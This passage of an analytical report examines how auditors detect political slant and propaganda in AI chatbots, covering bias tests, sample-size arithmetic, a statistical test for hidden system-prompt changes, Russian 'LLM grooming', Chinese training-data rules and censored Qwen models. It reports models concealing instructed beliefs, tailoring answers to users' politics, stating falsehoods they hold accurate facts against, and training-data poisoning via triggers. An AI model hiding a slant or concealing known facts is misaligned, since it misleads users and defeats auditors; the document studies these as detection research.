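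However, a model that is equally willing to help both sides can still have a default position. It could write equally good essays for and against rent caps, yet always say yes when asked neutrally whether a town should keep its cap. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-only answers to 43% of the Post's questions, and a high paired-prompt score would not have ruled that out.

The judge is another weak point. Suppose a model writes a left-wing essay worth 7 out of 10 and a right-wing essay worth 8, and the judge overrates left-wing writing by one point. Both essays get 8, and the model appears even-handed. Using judges from several companies helps only if they don't all lean the same way. According to Briefly, Anthropic conceded that people disagree about what counts as political bias and how to test for it.

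OpenAI published its own test in October 2025. The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model checked the answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side and amplifying a user's slanted language. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

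The 0.01% figure measures bias as a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it is much less reassuring than it looks. If 1% of responses concern politics, 0.01% of the total is 1% of the political ones. The test also relies on OpenAI's own definition of bias and its own judge. The Post's result for GPT-5.5 is so different partly because the Post counted any answer that left out one side, even if the answer was calm and accurate.

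Outsiders can rerun a published test, but developers can also train for its questions, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenarios. Questions the developer has not seen therefore give stronger evidence.

### Models that adapt to the user's politics

All these methods require a model to have a position to measure. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *Framing the Narrative* that this position depends partly on who seems to be asking. They tested ten models on ten disputed subjects in the United States, Britain and Australia, using questions from national election surveys as a baseline.

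One experiment changed only the vocabulary, for example by asking about "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of the matched pairs, and closed models in 4.2%. Another experiment built a claim into the question, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Answers to the two opposing versions differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 when only the vocabulary changed. The team cautions that the larger figure may partly reflect models agreeing with the claim itself rather than changing their view on the policy.

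The researchers also placed a short biography of the user before the survey questions, varying politics, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 profiles. The models' answers moved left for users described as liberal and right for those described as conservative. Stated politics had a much larger effect than any other attribute.

An audit that averages over users can miss a slant that changes with the user's politics. Suppose a model scores 3.6 with liberal users and 2.4 with conservative ones, where 3 is neutral. With equal numbers of each, it averages 3.0 and passes as balanced, although neither group received balanced answers. Questions written in one party's vocabulary may also produce a slant that the auditor then attributes to the model. A careful audit would therefore report the model's score for a user with no stated politics and how far that score shifts for each kind of user.

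This kind of adaptation isn't evidence of capture, since it gives each side what it wants to hear. But it makes capture harder to detect, because a developer accused of a slant can reply that the model was only following the user, and nobody can tell from a single conversation whether that is true.

### How many questions an audit needs

Even with a perfect judge, an auditor may ask too few questions. If a slant shows in a fraction f of conversations, and the auditor samples n conversations at random, the chance of never seeing it is

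(1 − f)ⁿ

If a slant shows in 0.5% of conversations, an audit of 300 random probes has a 0.995³⁰⁰ chance of missing it, or about 22%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor needs n = log(0.05) / log(0.995), or 598 probes.

| Share of conversations with the slant | Chance that 300 probes miss it | Probes for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
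| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

A single flagged answer does not establish a slant, because the judge may have flagged it wrongly. If 0.5% of answers are slanted and the judge wrongly flags 1% of fair ones, 300 probes will produce an average of 1.5 slanted answers and about three false alarms. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to examine each flagged answer by hand or repeat the question many times.

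The formula also holds only if the probes resemble real conversations. Someone who wanted to avoid detection would confine the slant to a subject the auditor is unlikely to ask about, such as one local election. Questions about national policy would never reveal that slant, however often the auditor repeated them.

Detecting a small change in a common behaviour takes even more data. Suppose the old version of a model supports a policy in 50% of its answers and the new version does so in 53%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the usual formula for the number of answers from each version is

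n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47] / (0.53 − 0.50)²

which comes to about 4,350. The first two numbers represent the significance level and the desired chance of detection. The difference is squared in the denominator, so small shifts are very expensive to find. A change from 50% to 60% would need only about 385 answers per version.

An auditor could collect 4,350 answers by asking 30 questions 145 times each. That would show fairly precisely whether the model had changed on those questions, but would reveal little about the rest of politics. Asking more questions supports general conclusions better than repeating the same ones. Generating 4,350 answers from each version may cost little, but the auditor must collect the old version's answers before the company withdraws it.

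### Testing for a shift between two versions

Kröger and Barkett propose a way to monitor a chatbot without deciding in advance what counts as left or right. They adapted a statistical test that Levin and colleagues had designed to detect whether two services use the same system prompt. The test asks only whether the answers have changed:

1. The auditor writes a set of open questions on a sensitive topic and collects several answers to each from the chatbot.
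2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again and collects the same number of answers.
3. A separate program turns every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, the auditor mixes the old and new answers, deals them at random into two new batches, and computes the similarity again. Repeating this many times shows how similar two batches would be if nothing had changed.
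5. The p-value is the share of random deals that are at least as dissimilar as the real batches. If it is below 0.05, the auditor reports a change.

If the real batches have a similarity of 0.91 and only 4 of 1,000 random shuffles produce 0.91 or less, the p-value is 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling within each question matters because answers about abortion differ from answers about taxes even if the model hasn't changed.

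To test the method, Kröger and Barkett added biased instructions to the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Some instructions told the model that it believed in a particular religion. Others told it to believe a political conspiracy theory but not to mention this, and the test questions covered general politics rather than the theory. The researchers also wrote a version of Grok 4's published system prompt with a conservative Christian outlook. Across all the experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

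These are excellent results for a test that needs no access to the model's internals. But every experiment changed a system prompt and left the weights alone, so they do not show how well the method would detect a change in training data. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this limitation and suggest that training changes may be harder to isolate. The experiment with Grok's prompt also used only one altered version, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the method would detect other changes.

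The test would probably report a change each time Grok was retrained, whether or not its political leaning had changed, because the new version's answers will differ in length, tone and vocabulary. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference. An auditor could run the same test on cooking and travel questions to see whether the political answers had changed more. Someone would still have to read or classify the answers to work out the direction of the change.

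Frequent monitoring produces more false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 topics every week runs 1,040 tests a year, and at a 5% significance level about 52 would show a change by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests corrects for this, but the new threshold of about 0.00005 requires more than 20,000 random reshuffles of the data per test and makes small shifts harder to detect.

The method also cannot detect a slant that was in the first public version and stayed in later ones, because there would be no shift to measure.

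The test seems better suited to one comparison. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so an auditor could run Grok through its programming interface with the published prompt and compare the answers with those of the consumer chatbot. A clear difference would suggest that the company was using another prompt or some other hidden layer, although different search settings could also explain it. If the answers matched, any slant would more probably come from the published prompt or the weights, and removing the prompt would help separate those two.

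### What American agencies ask of vendors

The July 2025 White House order against intentional partisan slant makes political neutrality a condition of selling models to federal agencies. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would push models to the right, but the Post's test a year later still found that most models leaned left.

Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and they don't have to prove neutrality through a particular test. Agencies are told to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. For purchases of language models, the Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 guidance requires at least an acceptable-use policy, user instructions, a document describing the model, system or data, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies can also ask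 about training, system prompts and the results of bias tests.

Outputs alone cannot show whether a vendor has complied, because the rule is about intent. GPT-5.5's 24 left-leaning answers would not be a breach if the leaning came from ordinary web text and OpenAI had tried to reduce it. A vendor that deliberately planted a slant on a few subjects could appear to comply and do well on every published test. Bias tests still give an agency reason to question a vendor, and they measure political slant, which matters to the agency's staff whatever its cause.

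The documents would expose some kinds of interference better than others. A full record of system prompts would have revealed the change behind Grok's remarks on South Africa. A rewritten corpus would be visible only if the vendor described its data in more detail than SpaceXAI did in its European summary. An agency could instead ask for a random sample of training documents before and after rewriting, and the instructions given to the model that rewrote them. Its staff could then see what the model had removed as false and added as missing.

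## Russian attempts to influence chatbots, and audits that disagree

The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that automatically republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by the developers of a multilingual model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

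The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned in early 2025 that these articles were probably flooding the training data of language models. Researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming". If it changed a model's judgements through training, it would be ideological capture by an outsider. The Chinese state articles in web corpora, by contrast, seem to have reached models without anyone intending it.

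### Evidence that the network publishes for crawlers

The American Sunlight Project's report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) says only that the network "appears" to be set up to flood language models. The main evidence is that so few people read it. According to a summary by the analysis site Re: Russia, the network's 67 Telegram channels average 43 subscribers, its X accounts average 23 followers, and its websites have no search function and often do not scroll properly. The Decoder puts one site's traffic at under 1,000 visitors a day.

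The websites are much easier for machines to use than for people. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points to the English site's sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages so that a crawler can quickly collect them all.

This evidence is all circumstantial. Sitemaps are common on sites that want search-engine traffic, and a site with few readers may have tried and failed to attract more. According to Resilience Media, the American Sunlight Project's report lists another motive, mass saturation, which means publishing in huge volume across many platforms. The Atlantic Council thinks the network probably also helps Russian news outlets evade sanctions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their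 budgets, and a total of 3.6 million articles could impress a sponsor. The network could have several of these purposes at once.

Its material also spreads through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda domains in Wikipedia's source lists and in the notes that X users attach to posts. As with the reposted Chinese state articles, blocking the original domains would not keep all of this material out of a training corpus.

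### Three audits with very different results

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers, as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) recounts. Three audits from the second half of 2026 gave figures from about 70% to under 10%:

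- In August, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported NewsGuard's test of ten Western chatbots on false claims that favour China. The claims were not Russian, so the result says little about Russian influence, but it shows how NewsGuard scores answers.
- In October, the Global Disinformation Index published GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The questions came from "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover.
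- In December, Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, described an audit they had just published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Their program generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Models and answers | What counts against a model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August | 10 Western chatbots | Repeating a false claim or declining to debunk it | 24% |
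| GDI, October | 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeating a contested or false claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro's figure is for questions about the narratives that propagandists were pushing, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), also sets out measures of whether an answer gives the Kremlin's perspective without corrective context and whether it cites a known propaganda outlet.

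### One question scored three ways

GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russia's defence ministry had said so in July 2026, but GDI says it had not happened. Mistral's answers fell into four types. The table applies each audit's published definition to these types and, for comparison, to a refusal. The only scores given by an auditor are GDI's in the first four rows.

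| Answer | GDI: repeats the claim | NewsGuard: fails | Greene and Shapiro: agrees with the narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence of Russian control | No | No | No |
| Russia says so, but its claims are sometimes exaggerated | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The defence ministry says so, with no caveat | Yes | Yes | Probably not, but it lacks corrective context |
| Russia has taken the village | Yes | Yes | Yes |
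| The model declines to answer | No | Yes | No |

If a model gave each of the first four answers once, GDI would report a rate of 75%, NewsGuard 50%, and Greene and Shapiro 25% for the same behaviour. Greene and Shapiro's separate measure of missing context would catch another of the four answers.

GDI also published enough detail to apply stricter definitions to its own data. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and flagged or contradicted it in 60%. For Mistral the figures were 48% and 20%. Multiplying by the overall rates gives the share of all answers:

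| Definition | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim in any way | 70% | 71% |
| Repeats it without flagging or contradicting it | 28% | 57% |
| Presents it as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models look the same under the broadest definition, but Mistral's rate is twice Claude's under the middle one. The broadest definition is a poor measure of whether a model misleads people, because a good correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects. GDI itself says that using a hostile source is acceptable if the model names it and gives context.

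NewsGuard's failure rate counts refusals as well as wrong answers, which can also hide what has changed. The rate fell from 49% to 35% between two August audits a year apart, but NewsGuard explains that the earlier figure was higher only because chatbots had often refused to answer. In the later audit they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were wrong.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos used finer categories when it tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or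 debunked the claims in some way. The share of bad answers is about 17%, or 48% if those that didn't mention the sanctions are included. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says it has since retired, so neither figure describes the chatbots most people were using.

### Question choice and sample size

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Even on the strictest reading, GDI's rates are 20% and 34%, well above Greene and Shapiro's. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions used in each audit.

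The Misinformation Review study shows how much the choice of questions matters. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% supported the disinformation, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers with such links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 were responses to questions the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no such links.

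Suppose a chatbot states falsehoods as fact in answer to 34% of data-void questions, as Mistral did, and 2% of other questions (an invented figure). An audit of data voids alone would report 34%. An audit in which they made up a tenth of the questions would report

0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.2%

Both results would be correct. The risk to an ordinary user depends on how often people ask about places like Volnoye, which only the companies can measure.

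Chatbots' answers depend on a question's wording as well as its topic. In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard put each of 15 false narratives to the chatbots in three styles, which UNITED24 Media lists as innocent, leading and malign. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a similar test of four chatbots by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. According to The Odessa Journal, slightly over 10% of answers to neutral questions in that test referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources, compared with roughly 25% for malicious ones. A malicious prompt tests whether someone can misuse a chatbot, which is a different risk from the chatbot misleading a person who asks in good faith.

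Greene and Shapiro's main explanation for the alarming results of earlier work, its small scale, is only partly convincing. A small sample makes an estimate noisy, but noise should push it down as often as up. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did for Volnoye, its 128 answers came from 16 questions. The 95% margin of error around the 70% rate is about 8 points if all the answers are independent, and about 22 if answers to the same question are always alike. Even the wider margin leaves the rate above 45%, so chance cannot explain the gap. Generating thousands of questions by program helps mainly because it gives auditors less room to pick the ones that produce striking answers.

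Audits this large need a program to score the answers, and the program can make errors. *SWARM* (2026) tested language models on 2,183 search results, in nine languages, which trained people had labelled for support of Russian propaganda. The best model had an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it. Chatbot answers may be easier or harder to score than search results, but the same mistake would inflate the measured rate of propaganda.

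### Text learned in training and text fetched by search

A chatbot may repeat a false claim because the model learned it in training and stores it in its weights, or because the chatbot searched the web and answered from pages added to the model's prompt. The answer looks the same to the user either way, but only a claim learned in training could amount to ideological capture.

The pages a chatbot finds depend on its search tool. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) notes that Claude searches with Brave, while Gemini uses Google's own index. It adds that state media do well in these searches because they are free to read, while many Western outlets have paywalls or block AI crawlers. If developers respect those blocks when collecting training data, the data could have the same imbalance.

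An auditor can separate the two routes with four tests, none of which is enough alone:

1. Turn search off. If the claim disappears, the chatbot was probably fetching it.
2. Compare dates. A model cannot have learned a claim that first appeared after its training data ended. Older claims could have come by either route.
3. Check citations. A link to a Pravda page suggests search, but a missing link proves little. GDI saw Claude search the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.
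4. Run a completion test on a base model, like the memorised-phrase test for Chinese state media. Failure may only mean that the model did not memorise the text.

The Institute of the Estonian Language ran a large version of the first test in June 2026. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute asked 60 models 75 questions on 14 narratives in English, Estonian and Russian, and scored the answers from 1 (repeats Russian talking points) to 5. The models had no web search, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Claude models took six of the top ten places, and Mistral's models ranked in the bottom third. The institute also used a Claude model to score the answers, though experts from the Estonian anti-propaganda group Propastop had checked its scoring.

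With search off, these differences must come from how the companies trained their models. But a model could score low without having learned from Russian propaganda. Some questions contained a false premise, and a model that tends to agree with users could repeat it without having seen it before.

DFRLab used the completion test on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open base model from Meta. It gave the model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text, had saved the article at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that text from Russian state media has entered the training data of at least one major model.

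The evidence about the Pravda network is much weaker. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not cover them. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had 37 English Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive holds roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one release contained all 40,000, they would make up about one page in 50,000. They could still be a large share of the text on an obscure subject.

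DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its own results cast doubt on this. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, and Llama could not reproduce any of the pages DFRLab tested. Meta may have filtered them out, or Llama may have been trained on them without memorising them. Some developers now filter deliberately. The TildeOpen team states in its paper that it removes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network.

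Research on data poisoning also does not settle how much text would be needed to change a model's outlook. DFRLab cites a finding that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a model, but such experiments typically plant a trigger, a particular phrase that sets off a particular response.

There is stronger evidence for influence through search than through training data. Chatbots have linked directly to Pravda pages, mostly on subjects with little other coverage. The claim about Volnoye dates from 19 July 2026, and Claude said it had found only Russian state media reports of it. None of these studies shows that Pravda articles changed a model's answers when search was turned off.

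The Misinformation Review study goes further and treats data voids as an alternative to deliberate grooming, but the two can work together. Independent newspapers don't report that a village hasn't been captured, so anyone who invents its capture also creates the data void. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. They used chatbots connected to search engines, so their results cannot rule out an effect on training data.

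In GDI's trial, blocking 191 known propaganda sites mostly kept them out of Claude's search results but barely changed how often Claude agreed with the false claim. The number of answers for which those sites appeared in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1, while the number that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, but *SWARM* suggests a reason for the result: blocklists miss most pages that support propaganda, because mainstream sites carry it too.

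### Regional models compared with their base

Fine-tuned models offer a cleaner way to study training, because an auditor can sometimes test the same model before and after. If A is how strongly a model supports a well-documented position, then

effect of fine-tuning = A(fine-tuned model) − A(base)

Both versions share the same pretraining, so whatever they learned there cancels out. With search off and identical prompts and settings, the difference comes from the fine-tuning. ("Base" here means the starting model, which may already have had some post-training.)

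*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three models built on it: Lapa and MamayLM, which serve Ukrainian users, and Saiga, which serves Russian ones. The researchers wrote ten pairs of opposing positions, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation or "one people" with Russians. For each pair, the models had to divide 100% between the two positions, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One version of the prompt asked for a structured analysis by a neutral historian, and the other asked for a quick conversational answer.

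Most people would expect the Ukrainian models to resist Russian narratives best. The averages for the analytical prompts in Russian show something else:

| Model | Support for the well-documented position | Difference from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | – |
| Lapa (Ukrainian) | 50.5% | −19.5 points |
| MamayLM (Ukrainian) | 77.5% | +7.5 points |
| Saiga (Russian) | 78% | +8 points |

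Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which the Ukrainian-oriented model resists Russian disinformation least. Lapa fits that description, but MamayLM, a Bulgarian-developed model also built for Ukraine, does not. It is safer to conclude that a model's intended audience does not predict its stance.

The researchers suggest that Lapa learned mostly from literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's Russian data included journalism that rebuts these narratives. This is a guess, since they did not examine either dataset. The comparison measures the effect of fine-tuning as a whole, including the method and the format of the examples, so it does not show which part changed the model.

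The models differed most clearly in how they weighed arguments. When asked in Russian whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the well-documented position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both listed much the same facts. Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as respectable counterarguments. An audit that counts only false statements could miss this difference. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that models can look neutral on conventional tests but still consistently frame the war in one side's terms.

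The scores are fragile. On the "one people" question, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, but gave that position only 35%, compared with 75% in the conversational version. Using 75% instead would raise Gemma's average to 74% and halve Saiga's advantage over it. Two of the models also gave word-for-word identical answers about Crimea, which is odd enough to justify checking for a recording error. Each model answered every prompt five times, but with randomness switched off the scores never changed, so the repeats added no information.

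The published charts also compare each model with the average of all four, which can hide the effect of fine-tuning. On the Russian conversational prompts, MamayLM was 0.4 points below that average and looked almost unchanged. But Gemma, its base model, was 6.1 points above the average, so MamayLM was 6.5 points below Gemma. On the analytical version of the prompts, MamayLM was 7.5 points above Gemma.

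This kind of comparison cannot detect propaganda that Gemma absorbed in pretraining. Detecting the Pravda network's influence at that stage would require a controlled experiment comparing models pretrained with and without its articles.

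## Chinese rules on training data, and tests of censored models

The Chinese government can tell developers in its own country what to leave out of a corpus and can inspect the result, whereas the operators of the Pravda network can only hope that developers train on their articles. Chinese developers' models are useful for research on detection because some of them generate falsehoods about subjects on which they also contain accurate information.

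### What Chinese law requires of training data

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 7, which covers training data, is less openly political. It requires lawful sources, respect for copyright and privacy, and efforts to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". The duty to uphold the core values therefore applies to the service as a whole, and the Measures don't expressly extend it to the training data.

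Since 15 July 2026, a newer rule has done so for companion chatbots, which offer users continuing emotional interaction. Their developers must use training data that complies with socialist core values, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* said of the draft that turning such wording into concrete compliance measures is a major challenge.

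The detailed practical requirements for chatbots in general are in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models appear in the tests below. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process that services able to influence public opinion must complete. It was developed from a 2024 technical document with the same title, reproduced by AGORA, which already called for providers to submit a safety assessment when they filed.

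Under the standard, developers should screen for "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category of 29 risks. Many would be uncontroversial elsewhere, such as promoting terrorism, discriminating by sex or invading someone's privacy. The first group is headed "content that violates the socialist core values concept" and includes harming the national image. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft of a companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

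### The numerical thresholds

| Stage | Minimum check | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| After collecting from it | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 test questions by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
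| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 5% rule selects against outlets that often cover forbidden subjects. If 60 of 1,000 articles sampled from a news site break the rules, the developer must leave out the whole site, so the model also loses its articles on unrelated subjects such as football and the weather. If only 40 do, the developer may collect the site and filter out the offending articles. Developers who use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. Its word for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

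The standard allows some unacceptable material. A corpus of a billion documents could pass the software check with 20 million documents that the software classifies as unacceptable. That allowance covers all 29 risks, so little of the material might be political. But keyword lists also miss some material, and a model trained on a corpus that meets the standard could still learn a good deal about events the government would prefer to hide.

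A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail the tests on refusals. It must answer questions on topics including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", and its answers must be acceptable. This probably encourages developers to train models to give approved answers, which are harder to recognise as censorship than refusals.

It is hard to know how strictly companies follow these rules. In a note to its translation of the standard, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release models. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that, according to the internet regulator, the services behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training and output content during a 2026 campaign, but it gives no figures for how the training data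 changed.

Under Article 19 of the 2023 law, providers must explain their training data's sources and labelling rules to inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets confidential. The Chinese state can therefore examine training data that users cannot see. Someone who chooses a Chinese chatbot could learn of the rules, since they are public, but many users abroad may not realise which model they are using. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues with Swedish government funding, points out that loose licences let companies build products on Chinese models without naming them. The influence on users of these products comes closer to ideological capture, because they may have no reason to look up the rules.

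### WanJuan and the claim about exported narratives

China also gives away training data. In August 2026, news sites reported that it was using this data to put Communist Party narratives into the world's chatbots. One of these reports, Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* (2026), retells Pierson and Wang's *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, a New York Times article published three days earlier.

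The Times article describes a government plan to make China a data powerhouse by the end of 2028 and to share its datasets abroad. Its main example is WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), a collection from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Pierson and Wang say WanJuan is designed to align with "mainstream Chinese values", and that China's exported datasets contain official narratives "in some cases".

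The only measured effect on American chatbots in either article comes from the *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues, which examined state media text from the web and did not test WanJuan. Neither article reports a test of a model trained on WanJuan. Pierson and Wang treat state media as an indirect influence and separately describe the exported data as something China wants developers to use. Christian Daily International combines the two subjects in its first sentence, so a reader could easily think that researchers had traced the bias in ChatGPT to exported datasets.

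The collection is large enough to matter in some languages. *WanJuan* (2023) describes the original release, which has more than 600 million text documents in Chinese and English, filtered partly for "safety". OpenDataLab, which published the 2025 release, says it has 300 billion tokens in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. That would be about 2% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model, but it could be a large part of the data for a model built mainly for Thai speakers.

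The paper on that release, *WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), lists "security filtering" among its processing steps. In the Thai data, this filter might mostly remove pornography and gambling, or it might also remove criticism of the Chinese government. Anyone can download the data, so outsiders could check by counting stances on China in a sample, as Ceron and colleagues did for American politics, and comparing the results with a sample of ordinary Thai web pages. To measure the effect on a model, they could repeat Waight and colleagues' retraining experiment with WanJuan in place of scripted news.

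More direct evidence about exported models comes from Colville and colleagues, who tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models. They found official "information guidance" in all of them, but their study is qualitative, so it doesn't reliably measure how often such guidance appears. They also note that Alibaba's Qwen was the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models that appeared on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Some guided answers appeared only in English. In *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, Colville (2025) suggests one possible explanation, that the regulator sees English speakers as a priority audience.

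### Testing models on facts they tend to hide

A Chinese chat service may censor answers both inside the model and outside it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports real-time censorship in three chatbots, including Qwen, along with answers that followed the official line. Researchers who download a model's weights can study the model without the service around it.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two censored Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion weights. Earlier tests of lie detectors mostly used models that researchers had trained to lie, and those lies may be unusually easy to detect. The Qwen models already stated falsehoods that nobody had trained into them for an experiment.

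The team built the test in stages:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong, Tibet and Covid.
2. The larger Qwen model answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores, using 10 to adjust its methods and 90 for the test.
3. GPT-4.1 mini, which answers freely on these subjects, answered each question 20 times. The team extracted the facts from its answers, kept those that appeared at least three times, and checked them with Gemini 3 Flash. This gave more than 1,500 reference facts.
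4. Each Qwen model answered every test question ten times. Gemini judged which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted and gave it an honesty score from 0 to 100.

The larger Qwen model contradicted at least one reference fact in 37% of its answers, the smaller one in 45%, and GPT-4.1 mini in 4%. The team chose questions on which the larger model had done badly, so these rates do not describe Qwen's answers about China in general. The selection also favoured questions that drew falsehoods over those that drew refusals, because a refusal scored 50 for accuracy and a fabrication scored close to 0.

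Yet both models sometimes gave accurate answers. For 69% of the reference facts, the larger model stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it over ten answers to the same question. One question asked which symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, and the reference facts included candles, the "Goddess of Democracy" statue and the image of Tank Man. A model is unlikely to guess such details. The larger model's weights contained the correct information for much of what it got wrong, but something in its training kept that information out of most answers.

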